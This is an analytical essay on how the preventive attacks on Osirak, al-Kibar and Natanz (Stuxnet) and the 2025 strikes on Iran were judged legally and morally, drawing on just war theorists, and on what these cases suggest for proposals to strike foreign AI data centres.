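# How Osirak, al-Kibar, Stuxnet and the 2025 Iran Strikes Were Morally Judged, and What That Suggests for Attacks on AI Facilities

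## The four attacks and the words used to judge them

States have several times attacked another country's nuclear programme to keep it from producing a bomb. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The malicious software Stuxnet broke uranium-enriching machines in Iran around 2010, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of the three target countries had a nuclear weapon when attacked, and all three belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which forbids them to build one. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long debated whether a state may use force against a weapon that does not exist yet. People have answered differently for each of these attacks, and some have changed their answer years later.

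### The attacks

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s dropped 16 tons of explosives on Osirak, Iraq's nearly finished research reactor 26 kilometres southeast of Baghdad. France had supplied the reactor, and Iraq had declared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, claimed responsibility for the raid two days later. Spector and Cohen recount in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* that he then told an American television interviewer every future Israeli prime minister would do the same in similar circumstances. Commentators use the name "Begin doctrine" for this policy of never letting an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction.

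Early on 6 September 2007, seven Israeli warplanes destroyed a building near al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. Seven months later, in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials said they thought it was a reactor for making plutonium, under construction since about 2001 with North Korean help and probably weeks or months of testing away from starting up. Syria had not yet loaded any fuel, and it denied that the building was a reactor. Israel said nothing officially until March 2018. Chachko (2018) points out in *The Al-Kibar Strike* that the American government and the foreign press had published much of the story long before then.

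Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Its makers wrote it to attack the controllers that run industrial equipment at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, where thousands of centrifuges were already running. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that the worm damaged 1,000 centrifuges, which were then taken out of service. Press accounts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has publicly admitted making it.

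On 13 June 2025 Israel began an air campaign against Iran's nuclear and military sites, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced it in a video the same day. American forces joined on 22 June, bombing the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The fighting lasted twelve days, and Israel and the United States both openly claimed their part in it. Iran's nuclear programme was much further along than Iraq's or Syria's had been. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Berenji, 2025) stresses that Iran had built up a lot of expertise and had widely dispersed and buried its plants. A second war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

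### Two routes to a bomb

Scholars call a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons "nuclear latency". *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) treats it as a spectrum of technologies and skills with no agreed cut-off. The technologies and skills a country needs depend on which of two materials it seeks.

The first is plutonium. When uranium fuel sits in a running reactor, some of its atoms absorb neutrons and turn into plutonium. Technicians then remove the spent fuel, dissolve it and extract the plutonium behind heavy shielding, a step called reprocessing. A country therefore needs a fuel plant and a reprocessing plant as well as the reactor. The Americans had found only the reactor in Syria, so the CIA expressed "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme. Spector and Cohen, however, thought there was little doubt about the reactor's purpose, because it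 was suited neither to electricity nor to research.

The second material is enriched uranium. Bombs need the rare isotope uranium-235, which makes up only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers link hundreds in chains.

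Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is only a short step from the 90 per cent that a bomb needs. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, and enrichment removes most of the others. Ignoring losses, reaching 3.67 per cent, the ceiling that Iran accepted in a 2015 agreement, means removing more than 800 of the 1,000 atoms, which leaves about 190. At 60 per cent about 12 remain, and at 90 per cent about 8. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس* ("The Agency"), a Persian-language news report. The report applies the IAEA's yardstick of roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, and 60 per cent of 440.9 is about 265.

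When a country pursues a nuclear weapon through plutonium, an attacker has a strong reason to strike the reactor before it starts running. Once it has been running, its core holds intensely radioactive waste, which a bomb could scatter over the surrounding country. Israel gave this reason for the timing of the 1981 raid in a letter to the UN Security Council, saying that Osirak was about to go "hot" and that a later attack would have caused mass harm to civilians. Spector and Cohen see the same constraint at al-Kibar. But a country that has just fuelled its first reactor is still a long way from a weapon. Even Begin, defending the raid, thought that Iraq would have had its first few bombs in two to four years, so accepting this deadline means accepting an attack years before the country could have a weapon.

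Centrifuge halls hold no such waste, so an attacker faces no such deadline. The difficulty is instead that the enriched uranium they produce fits into containers that a government can move or hide. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent has been unaccounted for since the June 2025 strikes.

### Safeguards and the treaty bargain

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and to let the IAEA check. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. Inspectors keep accounts of a country's nuclear material, review the design of its plants and visit the sites to compare what they find with what the government has declared, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) explains.

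The three target countries were in different positions under this bargain. Iraq was in good standing. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the Osirak raid, recorded that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA had found them satisfactorily applied. It also noted that Israel had never joined the treaty. Syria had not told the IAEA about al-Kibar, although its agreement with the agency required it to report any nuclear facility from the planning stage. Iran was in between. IAEA inspectors had been visiting its facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, but Iran was also accumulating uranium far beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement, which the United States had abandoned in 2018.

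Safeguards provide only limited evidence for judging these attacks. They track material and buildings, and they cannot settle what a government intends to do in five years' time. They can also fail to give an answer, as in November 2026, when the IAEA reported that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. This is a gap in knowledge, and Libnanews rightly warns against treating it as evidence of diversion.

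### Pre-emptive and preventive force

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another's territory or political independence. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, the exception applies once a state has been attacked. Lawyers disagree about whether it also applies when a state sees an attack coming.

Those who think a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked usually go back to 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that Britain could justify this only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment of deliberation". Lawyers still call this the Caroline standard, and its main requirement is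 imminence, meaning that the attack must be about to happen.

Force that meets the standard is pre-emptive. Preventive force is used against a threat that may arise later but is not imminent. The international lawyer Nicholas Tsagourias, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Actions in Syria and the Outer Limits of Self-Defence* (2025), gives Israel's opening of the Six-Day War in 1967 as a good example of pre-emption. He distinguishes the two partly by what the defender can know. A state that pre-empts can point to an enemy's demonstrable intention and ability to attack, whereas a state that acts preventively is responding to a risk while the enemy's plans and timing remain uncertain.

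A panel that advised the UN in 2004 accepted pre-emption if the threatened attack was imminent, no other means would stop it and the response was proportionate. It told states considering preventive force to take their evidence to the Security Council. The panel reasoned that if the Council refused to authorise force, there would by definition still be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment.

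By these definitions the Osirak and al-Kibar raids were preventive. So was Stuxnet, which slowed a plant that had made no bomb-grade uranium. June 2025 is the hardest of the four to classify, because Iran's enriched uranium was so close to bomb grade, but Berenji also calls it a preventive war, an attack on Iran while it was weak and before it had armed. Governments don't reliably follow this distinction in the labels they use. Begin called the Osirak raid "anticipatory self-defense", a phrase that covers both preemption and prevention. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 promised to act "preemptively" even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain, which is prevention.

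Defenders of such attacks keep the requirement of imminence but reinterpret it. Under two sets of principles that Tsagourias discusses, one from the London institute Chatham House and one that Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted, a state should weigh how grave the threatened attack would be and whether it will have another chance to stop it with less harm. On that reading, the date a reactor receives its fuel matters a good deal. Critics object that almost any feared weapon could then count as imminent, and that states would be free to bomb one another on speculation. According to Chachko, most international lawyers agree with the critics.

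### The just war tests

An attack's legality under the UN Charter does not settle whether it was morally right. Philosophers who address the moral question mostly use the just war tradition, a body of thought about when and how one may fight that goes back at least to medieval theologians. Five of its tests come up repeatedly in arguments about these attacks.

- Just cause: the attacker needs a grave enough wrong or danger to answer. In 1981 Israel claimed that Osirak was built to produce Hiroshima-sized bombs for use against Israelis.
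- Last resort: peaceful means must have failed or have no serious prospect of working. Israel bombed al-Kibar without first asking the IAEA to investigate it.
- Proportionality: the harm that the attack does must not outweigh the harm that it averts. The twelve days of war in June 2025 set Iran back, on early intelligence estimates, by somewhere between several months and a few years.
- Legitimate authority: only a body with the right to decide on war may start one. The Security Council authorised none of the four attacks.
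- Discrimination: attackers must aim at military targets and spare civilians. Stuxnet broke machines rather than people, though it also spread to computers that had nothing to do with Natanz.

### Why the attacks come up in debates about AI

Some people expect artificial intelligence to become at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and ask whether a state could rightly stop another from building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI smarter than humans could wipe them out, called in 2023 for an international ban whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a proposal that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) revisits. Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) defends a scheme in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and likens it to the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. *Superpowers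 and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Data centres have already been attacked, but for a different reason. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon's account in Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had been investigating the centres' support for the enemy's military, so their objection was to how the computers were being used, not to any AI that might later be built on them.

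## Moral arguments about striking before a threat is ready

The moral dispute about preventive force is mostly about just cause. Nearly everyone agrees that a state may fight off an attack, and most agree that it may forestall an imminent one. They disagree about whether a danger that might emerge years from now can ever be a good enough reason to kill people today.

### Grotius: a possible wrong is not yet a wrong

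Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist whose account of just war still anchors the subject, thought that it could not. Reichberg and Syse (2025), in *Preventive war is wrong*, restate his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A war needs a just cause. Without one, no amount of care about authority, last resort or proportionality makes the war right, though it may make the war less bad.
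2. Another state gives just cause only by a wrong that it has done, is doing or is about to do.
3. A state that might attack at some unknown point in the future has not yet done any such wrong.
4. So nobody has a just cause for attacking it.

The case against striking early rests mostly on the claim that only an actual or imminent wrong can justify an attack. Reichberg and Syse support this claim by a comparison with punishment, since nobody may punish a person for a crime he might commit later. Grotius granted that leaders do think about weakening a rival before it grows too strong, but he called this a reason of utility and not of justice. He also accepted that his view leaves some danger in place, writing that "complete security is never guaranteed to us". Reichberg and Syse published their restatement of the argument to condemn the strikes on Iran that were then under way.

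One objection to the comparison with punishment is that a state can bomb a reactor to remove a danger without wanting to punish anyone. A Grotian can answer, without appealing to punishment, that the engineers and guards at an unfinished reactor may be doing nothing that threatens anyone, and that the attacker kills them for what their government may decide years later.

A more awkward difficulty for the Grotian ban comes from the philosopher Edward Feser, who accepts it. In *Preventive war and the U.S. attack on Iran*, Feser (2025) argues that destroying a hostile state's nuclear programme pre-empts an attack in its very earliest stages if that state is already at war with you, has repeatedly threatened to destroy you, and has spent years seeking the weapon that would let it do so. He thinks that Israel could make this case against Iran and that the United States could not, since Iran had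 no plausible means of destroying the United States. But his conditions don't require the attack to be near. A hostile state could meet all of them ten years before it had a weapon, and it is hard to see what the ban would still forbid between two declared enemies.

Feser contrasts the Grotian line with a "realist" one, whose members saw relations between states as closer to lawlessness. The jurist Emer de Vattel, who belonged partly to each camp, allowed preventive war against a state that endangered one's existence, intended to do so and had already shown signs of wrongdoing. The threatened state must also have asked for guarantees without getting them.

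### Walzer's test of sufficient threat

The American political theorist Michael Walzer looked for a line between Vattel's permissive conditions and the Caroline standard, which he found too strict. Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, which appeared in 1977, rejects any attack that is "merely preventive", because it means making war on soldiers who are doing nothing threatening. But he does not think that a state must wait until the enemy is on the point of attacking. It may strike once it faces a "sufficient threat", by which he means three things together:

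- the enemy plainly intends to injure it;
- the enemy is preparing actively enough to make that intention a real danger;
- waiting, or doing anything short of fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Boasts, insults and the ordinary military build-up of an arms race do not count, unless the build-up breaks a limit the two sides have agreed on, formally or tacitly.

Walzer's main example is the Six-Day War. On 14 May 1967 Egypt put its forces on maximum alert, and four days later it expelled the UN peacekeepers from Sinai and Gaza. It closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships on 22 May, and a week later President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be the destruction of Israel. Israel attacked on 5 June. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start a war, but he still calls the Israeli strike legitimate. Egypt could keep its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely,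 whereas Israel relied on reservists whom it could not keep in uniform for long. If Israel had let Nasser have his victory, it would have been open to attack at any time.

The book came out four years before the Osirak raid, so readers have to apply its test to the raid themselves. Hostile intent is easy to show, because Iraq was formally at war with Israel. But a research reactor is much weaker evidence of active preparation, and Iraq broke no agreed limit by building it, since it had accepted inspections. Syria's case is weaker on this point, because it hid al-Kibar in breach of its agreement with the IAEA. Israel's best argument was that it could not wait, because the reactor was about to go "hot". Walzer took up that argument in 2002 in *No Strikes*, a New Republic essay against the coming invasion of Iraq. He described it as "now or never" for Israel, since the threat was not imminent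 but an immediate attack was the only reasonable action against it.

He did not quite endorse the raid. He wrote that people sometimes cite it as a justified preventive attack, and that if the argument applied to Israel in 1981, it did not apply to the United States in 2002. He also drew a lesson from the raid that its admirers tend to leave out, which is that inspectors can dismantle things that are dangerous to bomb, so the "now or never" problem is a reason to get inspectors in. In a 2011 talk at the University of Oxford, Tamar Meisels defended the raid more firmly as legitimate prevention that killed far fewer people than a later attack would have.

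Critics of Walzer's test say it is too flexible, because every government that wants a war thinks the threat is sufficient. Nuclear programmes make the problem worse. Patrick Sullivan, who directs the Modern War Institute at West Point, doubts that a nuclear programme has any clear tipping point. Waiting for an enemy's first nuclear test is too dangerous, because a failed strike might then bring a nuclear reply. But if a state sets the deadline early enough to be safe, it can justify attacking a peaceful energy programme, since every weapons programme uses the same research and plants.

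Walzer admits that the phrase is vague. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Just and Unjust War in the 21st Century* (2017), a transcript of a public conversation, he replies that all such decisions are judgment calls but not merely subjective, because leaders must defend them to others with reasons and evidence. That is a fair reply, but in nuclear cases much of the evidence is secret, and the leaders who make the decision also choose how much of it to show.

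His own view of prevention hasn't softened much. In that conversation he said, "I don't think preventive wars are a good idea." When Kupfer (2026) interviewed him in *On War* after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran again, he still found preventive war much harder to justify than pre-emption, because a distant threat leaves time for deterrence, diplomacy and alliances. He cited the repeated Cold War calls for the West to strike the Soviet Union first, and said it was smart to wait. This argument relies on how the Cold War turned out, which nobody in 1950 could have known.

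### Luban's exception for rogue states

David Luban, an American legal philosopher, defends the ban on striking first on different grounds, which lead him to an exception. He reasons as a rule consequentialist, asking which rule would have the best results if states generally followed it. In his view, the ban is justified mainly because it prevents wars, and much less because it protects the sovereignty of the state that would be attacked. He rejects a general doctrine that would let any state strike at any distant threat, because it would make wars frequent and routine. But he argues that a narrower doctrine, covering only serious threats from rogue states, would permit few wars and might under certain conditions have better results than a complete ban.

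Luban (2016), a Russian translation of the central part of his 2004 article *Preventive War*, rules out force to defend a country's interest in a rising standard of living, and force against a threat unless the target's own deliberate acts make it grave. Luban thinks that without these limits a doctrine of preventive war would justify too many wars.

Henry Shue, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that a state could keep the exception narrow in practice. In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (2005), he develops a point from the strategist Thomas Schelling that Luban also mentions. When states generally do not attack first, each of two rivals has good reason to think the other will wait. That makes it safe for each to wait, which makes waiting safer still. But if both believe that preventive attack is permissible, then even if neither is aggressive, each has reason to fear a first strike and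 therefore to strike first, and each knows this about the other.

Limiting the permission to rogue states breaks the circle only if everyone can tell in advance which states are rogue. Shue thinks the American strategy of 2002 threatened every government that the Bush administration called a rogue state at any given time. A government that feared ending up on the list gained a new reason to attack first. Shue quotes John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, who defended the invasion of Iraq partly on the ground that Saddam Hussein had kept a "coterie" of scientists able to build nuclear weapons. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ such people. Preventive war also needs better intelligence than pre-emption does, because it requires identifying the attacker before there is any attack to see.

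But Shue makes a concession that leaves room for Luban. Some enemies are determined to attack whatever anyone else does, so a threat to strike them first gives them no new reason to attack. The argument from mutual fear fails against such an enemy, though the threat might still make the enemy desperate. Writing about attacks on the United States, Shue thought that the Taliban government in Afghanistan had been such an enemy, but he knew of no government then in power that was, including Iran's and North Korea's. A defender of Luban can accept most of this, because an exception that almost never applies is consistent with a rule consequentialist's aim of having few wars.

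### Buchanan and Keohane: answering to others before and after

Shue's worry is largely about who decides, and the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane start there. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, begin from the basic rights of all human beings, whatever their country. Force is sometimes permissible to stop massive violations of those rights that are already under way, and they see no reason to rule it out in principle when such violations are still to come. What worries them is that a state acting alone can be mistaken, or can dress up its own interests as prevention. They conclude that preventive force is justifiable only inside an institution that holds states to account, and they propose one:

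1. A state that wants to act signs a contract with a diverse group of other states, puts its evidence to the UN Security Council, and agrees in advance to a later review.
2. After the action an impartial body examines whether what the state said was accurate and whether what it did was proportionate.
3. The states that opposed the action answer for the accuracy of their statements too.
4. Sanctions fall on one side or the other, depending on the findings.
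5. If the Council blocks the action, the state may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which applies its own checks before and after.

Holding opponents of action accountable is the unusual part, because under the present rules a government that vetoes action faces no penalty if it turns out to have been wrong about the danger.

Buchanan and Keohane foresee that a powerful state might lose the review and refuse to pay, so they suggest that it deposit the money beforehand, as in the settlement that ended the American hostage crisis with Iran in 1981. They also foresee that a permanent member of the Security Council would veto an unwelcome finding. The Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that they would pass with nine votes and could not be vetoed.

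Their scheme deals less well with the need for surprise. The Israeli pilots who flew to Osirak depended on surprise, and a state that argues its case before the Security Council warns its target. This might not be a fatal problem when the target is a half-built reactor, since Iraq could have added air defences but could not have moved the building, but a government can hide enriched uranium while the Council debates. One can answer that the delay is useful because it gives inspectors a chance, but that will not persuade a state that expects the target to use the time to hide things. It is also unclear why a country strong enough to act alone would sign up.

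### Facts and evidence

The reviewers would have to report whether the attacker's claims were true and whether it was reasonable to make them. Philosophers draw the same distinction between fact-relative and evidence-relative justification. An act has fact-relative justification if the facts justify it, whatever the agent believed. It has evidence-relative justification if the evidence the agent had when acting justifies it, and a sincere belief is not enough for either kind.

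Suppose a state bombs a reactor in a neighbouring country because its spies have obtained drawings of a bomb, orders for warhead parts and a recording in which the neighbour's president plans to use the weapon. Exiles who want a war have skilfully forged all of it, and the reactor was making medical isotopes. The raid may well pass the evidence-relative test, but it fails the fact-relative one. Now suppose instead that the attackers act on a rumour, having refused to read the inspectors' reports, and the rubble turns out to contain a bomb workshop and orders to use the bomb. This raid may pass the fact-relative test, but it fails the evidence-relative one.

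Real cases are less clear because people disagree about which facts matter. If Walzer is right about Egypt's intentions, no Egyptian attack was coming when Israel struck first in 1967. Anyone who thinks that only a coming attack can justify a first strike must say that Israel was at best justified by the evidence it had. Walzer can say that it was justified on the facts as well, because his test is whether Israel was in serious danger, and he thinks it was. In Buchanan and Keohane's account, both the facts and the evidence count against the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine months after it began, they noted, the United States had shown neither that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction nor that there had been good reason to believe so.

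Leaders can only act on the evidence they have, so the evidence-relative test is the natural one for advising or blaming them. The facts matter more to the people who were bombed, whose claim to compensation is no weaker if convincing forgeries misled the attackers. Some philosophers call an act "justified" only when it passes both tests, on the evidence and on the facts. A workshop later found in the rubble bears on whether the raid was right on the facts, but it cannot improve the evidence the attackers had. Many of us still judge people by results they did not control, which philosophers discuss as moral luck.

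*Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* tests the evidence for a strike by how certain the coming wrong is, rather than how soon it would happen. Certainty usually increases as a threat gets nearer, which makes it hard to decide when to act. Buchanan and Keohane observe that Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 they would have to sacrifice much more to stop it.

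### A calculation with invented numbers

People who judge actions by their consequences would naturally weigh expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Posner and Sykes (2005) take an approach of this general kind in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*. They model a state's decision to use force against a "rogue" state and argue that under certain conditions the law should allow self-defence before an attack is imminent.

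A simple version needs five quantities. Call the chance that the threat matures if nobody strikes *p*, and the deaths if it does *H*. Let *r* be the share of that risk which the strike removes, *D* the deaths that the strike itself causes, and *B* the expected deaths from backlash, such as retaliation or a wider war. If the target responds by working harder on its weapon, that belongs in *r*, so as not to count it twice. Then

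expected lives saved = (*r* × *p* × *H*) − *D* − *B*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threat has a 10 per cent chance of maturing and would then kill 100,000 people. The expected harm of doing nothing is 10,000 deaths. The strike kills 500 people and carries a 5 per cent chance of a wider war that would kill 30,000, which adds 1,500 expected deaths. The strike's own expected toll is therefore 2,000 deaths, whether or not it works.

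| Share of the risk removed | Chance of the threat maturing after the strike | Expected deaths averted | Expected lives saved, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 20% | 8% | 2,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 9% | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| −20% | 12% | −2,000 | −4,000 |

The danger, the harm from the bombs and the backlash are the same in every row. The verdict changes when the strike removes less than 20 per cent of the danger, and an attacker who knows everything else may still not know how much the strike would remove. A strike that delays a programme reduces the risk only if something useful happens during the delay, such as a treaty or a change of government.

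The share is negative when an attack makes the weapon more likely. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the term "preventive war paradox" for successful attacks that leave the attacker less secure. Sullivan, following him, argues that Osirak was such a case, because Saddam Hussein responded by increasing the nuclear program's funding and number of scientists tenfold. Historians dispute how much of this increase the raid caused, but the case is directly relevant to the last row.

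People often argue that a terrible enough harm makes the other numbers unimportant. Richard Haass, Walzer's interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations, recalled Vice President Dick Cheney's view that even a 1 per cent chance of weapons of mass destruction reaching the wrong hands was intolerable. The formula partly supports Cheney's view. A 1 per cent chance of a million deaths gives the same 10,000 expected deaths as before, so the table does not change. At a 10 per cent chance, the strike would be expected to save as many lives as it took if it removed only 2 per cent of the risk. But if it increased the risk by 20 per cent, it would cause 22,000 expected deaths, compared with 4,000 at a 1 per cent chance. A larger harm makes a successful strike more valuable and a strike that backfires more harmful, so it still matters whether the strike would reduce the risk or increase it.

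The calculation also leaves out concerns raised in the other positions. It covers one strike at a time, while Luban and Shue worry about what happens when every state feels entitled to do the same sum. It also counts the deaths that the attacker inflicts the same as those that it fails to prevent. In the top row, where the strike looks best, the threat has a 10 per cent chance of materialising, so nine times out of ten it would have come to nothing even if nobody had struck. If only consequences count, the attacker in those nine cases has acted reasonably on its evidence, yet it has killed 500 people to stop something that was never going to happen. Grotius would say that it had no right to kill them even in the tenth case, when the threat would have materialised.

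## Osirak: condemned in 1981, praised after 1991, doubted since

Opinion about Osirak, the oldest of the four attacks, has turned twice. In June 1981 every government that spoke about the raid at the United Nations, except Israel's, condemned it. Ten years later an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, UN inspectors found a secret Iraqi bomb programme, and the American defence secretary thanked the Israeli pilots. Since about 2005 scholars drawing on the accounts of Iraqi scientists have argued that the raid hardly delayed an Iraqi bomb and may have brought one closer. The people judging the raid changed their beliefs about Iraq, above all about how much of the danger it had removed, but few changed their moral principles.

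### Israel's case

The day after the raid, Israel sent the Security Council a letter, which Chachko quotes at length. The government said it had learned from sources "whose reliability is beyond any doubt" that the reactor was designed to make bombs and that Israel would be their target. It also cited the danger of fallout over Baghdad once the reactor went "hot", and said it had chosen a Sunday because the foreign staff would be away.

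Ruys (2018), in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*, recounts further arguments that Israeli diplomats made in the debates that followed. They said that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and that its officials had called for an Arab atomic bomb. They also said that Iraq had turned down a less dangerous fuel that France offered, had insisted on weapons-grade uranium, and had so much oil that it hardly needed nuclear energy. They argued that inspections were weak because the IAEA had to announce routine visits in advance, Iraqi officials always accompanied the inspectors, and Iraq could keep them out for a time, as it had for a few months in 1980 on the grounds that an Iranian air raid had left the site unsafe.

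Some of this evidence was discredited within days. The US Congressional Research Service checked the Iraqi statements that Israel had cited and reported on 15 June that several were out of context or could not be found. In one of these, Saddam Hussein had supposedly announced that the reactor was meant for use against Israel. Two days later the Washington Post reported that at least six of Begin's claims were wrong, misleading or disputed by French or American officials.

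The letter also stated, wrongly, that no foreign expert had been hurt. According to Ruys, the raid killed four people, including a French technician. The Sunday timing suggests that Israel wanted to spare the foreigners, and the mistake alone does not prove bad faith. But the government stated the absence of foreign casualties as fact one day after the bombing, when it could not visit the site.

The fallout argument matters more because Israel used it to explain why it could not wait. Israel claimed that bombing the reactor after it started up would have spread fallout over Baghdad. Experts disagreed about this at the time, and Richard Wilson, a physicist who inspected the ruined reactor in December 1982, rejected the claim. If he was right, Israel had more time to try other measures than it said it did.

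Israel had already tried several other ways to stop the reactor, which Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, describes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Israel repeatedly asked France to cancel the sale, then leaked warnings about the reactor to the press. In April 1979 explosions hit the French warehouse where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Assassins killed three scientists working on the project. Ramberg treats the sabotage and the killings as part of Israel's campaign, while Ruys reports Israel's role in the explosions only as a suspicion. Israel had not taken its evidence to the Security Council or the IAEA, and several governments, including the American one, said it should have.

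Some senior Israeli officials weren't convinced either. When Begin put the plan to his security cabinet on 14 October 1980, Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin and Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb at all. Their doubts count against the raid on the evidence-relative test. Begin had heard Saguy's objections, and he overrode them because he was unwilling to rely on deterrence for Israel's survival.

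### The Begin doctrine

Israel ended its letter with the promise that became known as the Begin doctrine: "Under no circumstances will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of ...". Taken literally, this covers any enemy with a weapons programme at any stage, with no requirement that the threat be imminent and no standard for how sure Israel must be before it acts.

Israel's diplomats made a legal case for the policy. They cited the *Caroline* affair and argued that no state has to absorb a first blow that may be fatal. They then went further than the *Caroline* standard allows, arguing that nuclear weapons had widened the right of self-defence. On this view, a state may act earlier against a more destructive weapon. Ruys notes that this closely resembles the American National Security Strategy of 2002, which also tied the case for early action to the size of the threat.

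A state that announces such a policy gives its enemies an incentive to hide their reactors, which is one reason the raid was hard to repeat. Israel applied the doctrine again in 2007, against a reactor that Syria had hidden, and that time hardly any government protested.

### The replies of 1981

France had built and sold the reactor, so it had its own reputation to defend. Its representative told the Security Council that it would be "absurd" for a country that wanted a bomb to use a reactor like Osirak. There were simpler ways, he said, such as buying centrifuges or building a reactor that ran on natural uranium. Iraq later acquired centrifuge technology from West Germany.

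Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that his inspectors had last visited in January 1981, were due back later in June, and had found no diversion of nuclear material. He also rejected an Israeli claim about a hidden vault under the reactor, saying the agency knew of the space and nobody could make plutonium there. Chachko reports that he called the raid "an attack on the safeguards system". He was concerned that because Israel had bombed a country that passed its inspections, other governments might well conclude that inspections would not protect them.

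Governments also rejected Israel's legal theory. China and Mexico said that self-defence requires an actual armed attack, and that there had been none. Britain and Sierra Leone instead applied the Caroline standard and thought Israel had plainly failed to meet it. Ireland, Algeria and many others warned that a right to strike at future dangers would have no limits, because each state would judge the danger for itself. Ruys concludes from these speeches that governments firmly rejected preventive self-defence but were divided, and still are, on whether a state may act against an imminent attack.

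On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The Council condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats" in future, which amounts to rejecting the Begin doctrine as well as the raid. It also called on Israel to put its own nuclear plants under safeguards and said Iraq was entitled to redress for the damage.

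The Security Council did not impose sanctions, which Iraq's foreign minister attributed to American protection. The American delegate, Jeane Kirkpatrick, had confined her criticism to Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. In November the General Assembly denounced Israeli "aggression" and asked all states to stop supplying Israel with arms. The resolution passed by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions and only Israel and the United States opposed. So almost all governments agreed that the raid was wrong, but they agreed much less on what penalty Israel should face.

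### The lawyers who defended the raid

The American lawyer Anthony D'Amato, who defended the raid, wrote that scholars were "nearly unanimous" in finding it illegal. The few defences relied on different arguments, and Ruys answers each of them.

Neil Kaplan accepted that no Iraqi attack was imminent. He argued that Israel could plausibly have believed that Iraq was making bombs to use against it, and that a threat to a country's existence justifies acting sooner. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, made a similar argument before a Senate committee. Ruys replies that a weapons programme is not an attack. States mostly seek nuclear weapons to deter others, since a government that used them first would expect to be devastated in return. Begin refused to rely on that expectation to restrain Iraq.

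D'Amato rejected the self-defence argument. He argued instead that the Charter's ban on force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence" did not apply, because Israel had neither taken land nor changed Iraq's government. He still thought Israel owed Iraq compensation for the reactor and the deaths. Ruys answers that the Charter's drafters meant the ban to cover all force, including small operations.

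Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli specialist in the law of war, defended the raid by arguing that Israel and Iraq were still formally at war, which would make it one more battle in an unfinished conflict. But the UN Charter does not permit bombing on the basis of a dormant state of war, and Israel had not used this argument to justify the raid legally. Israel had also rejected the same reasoning in 1951, when Egypt used it to restrict passage through the Suez Canal.

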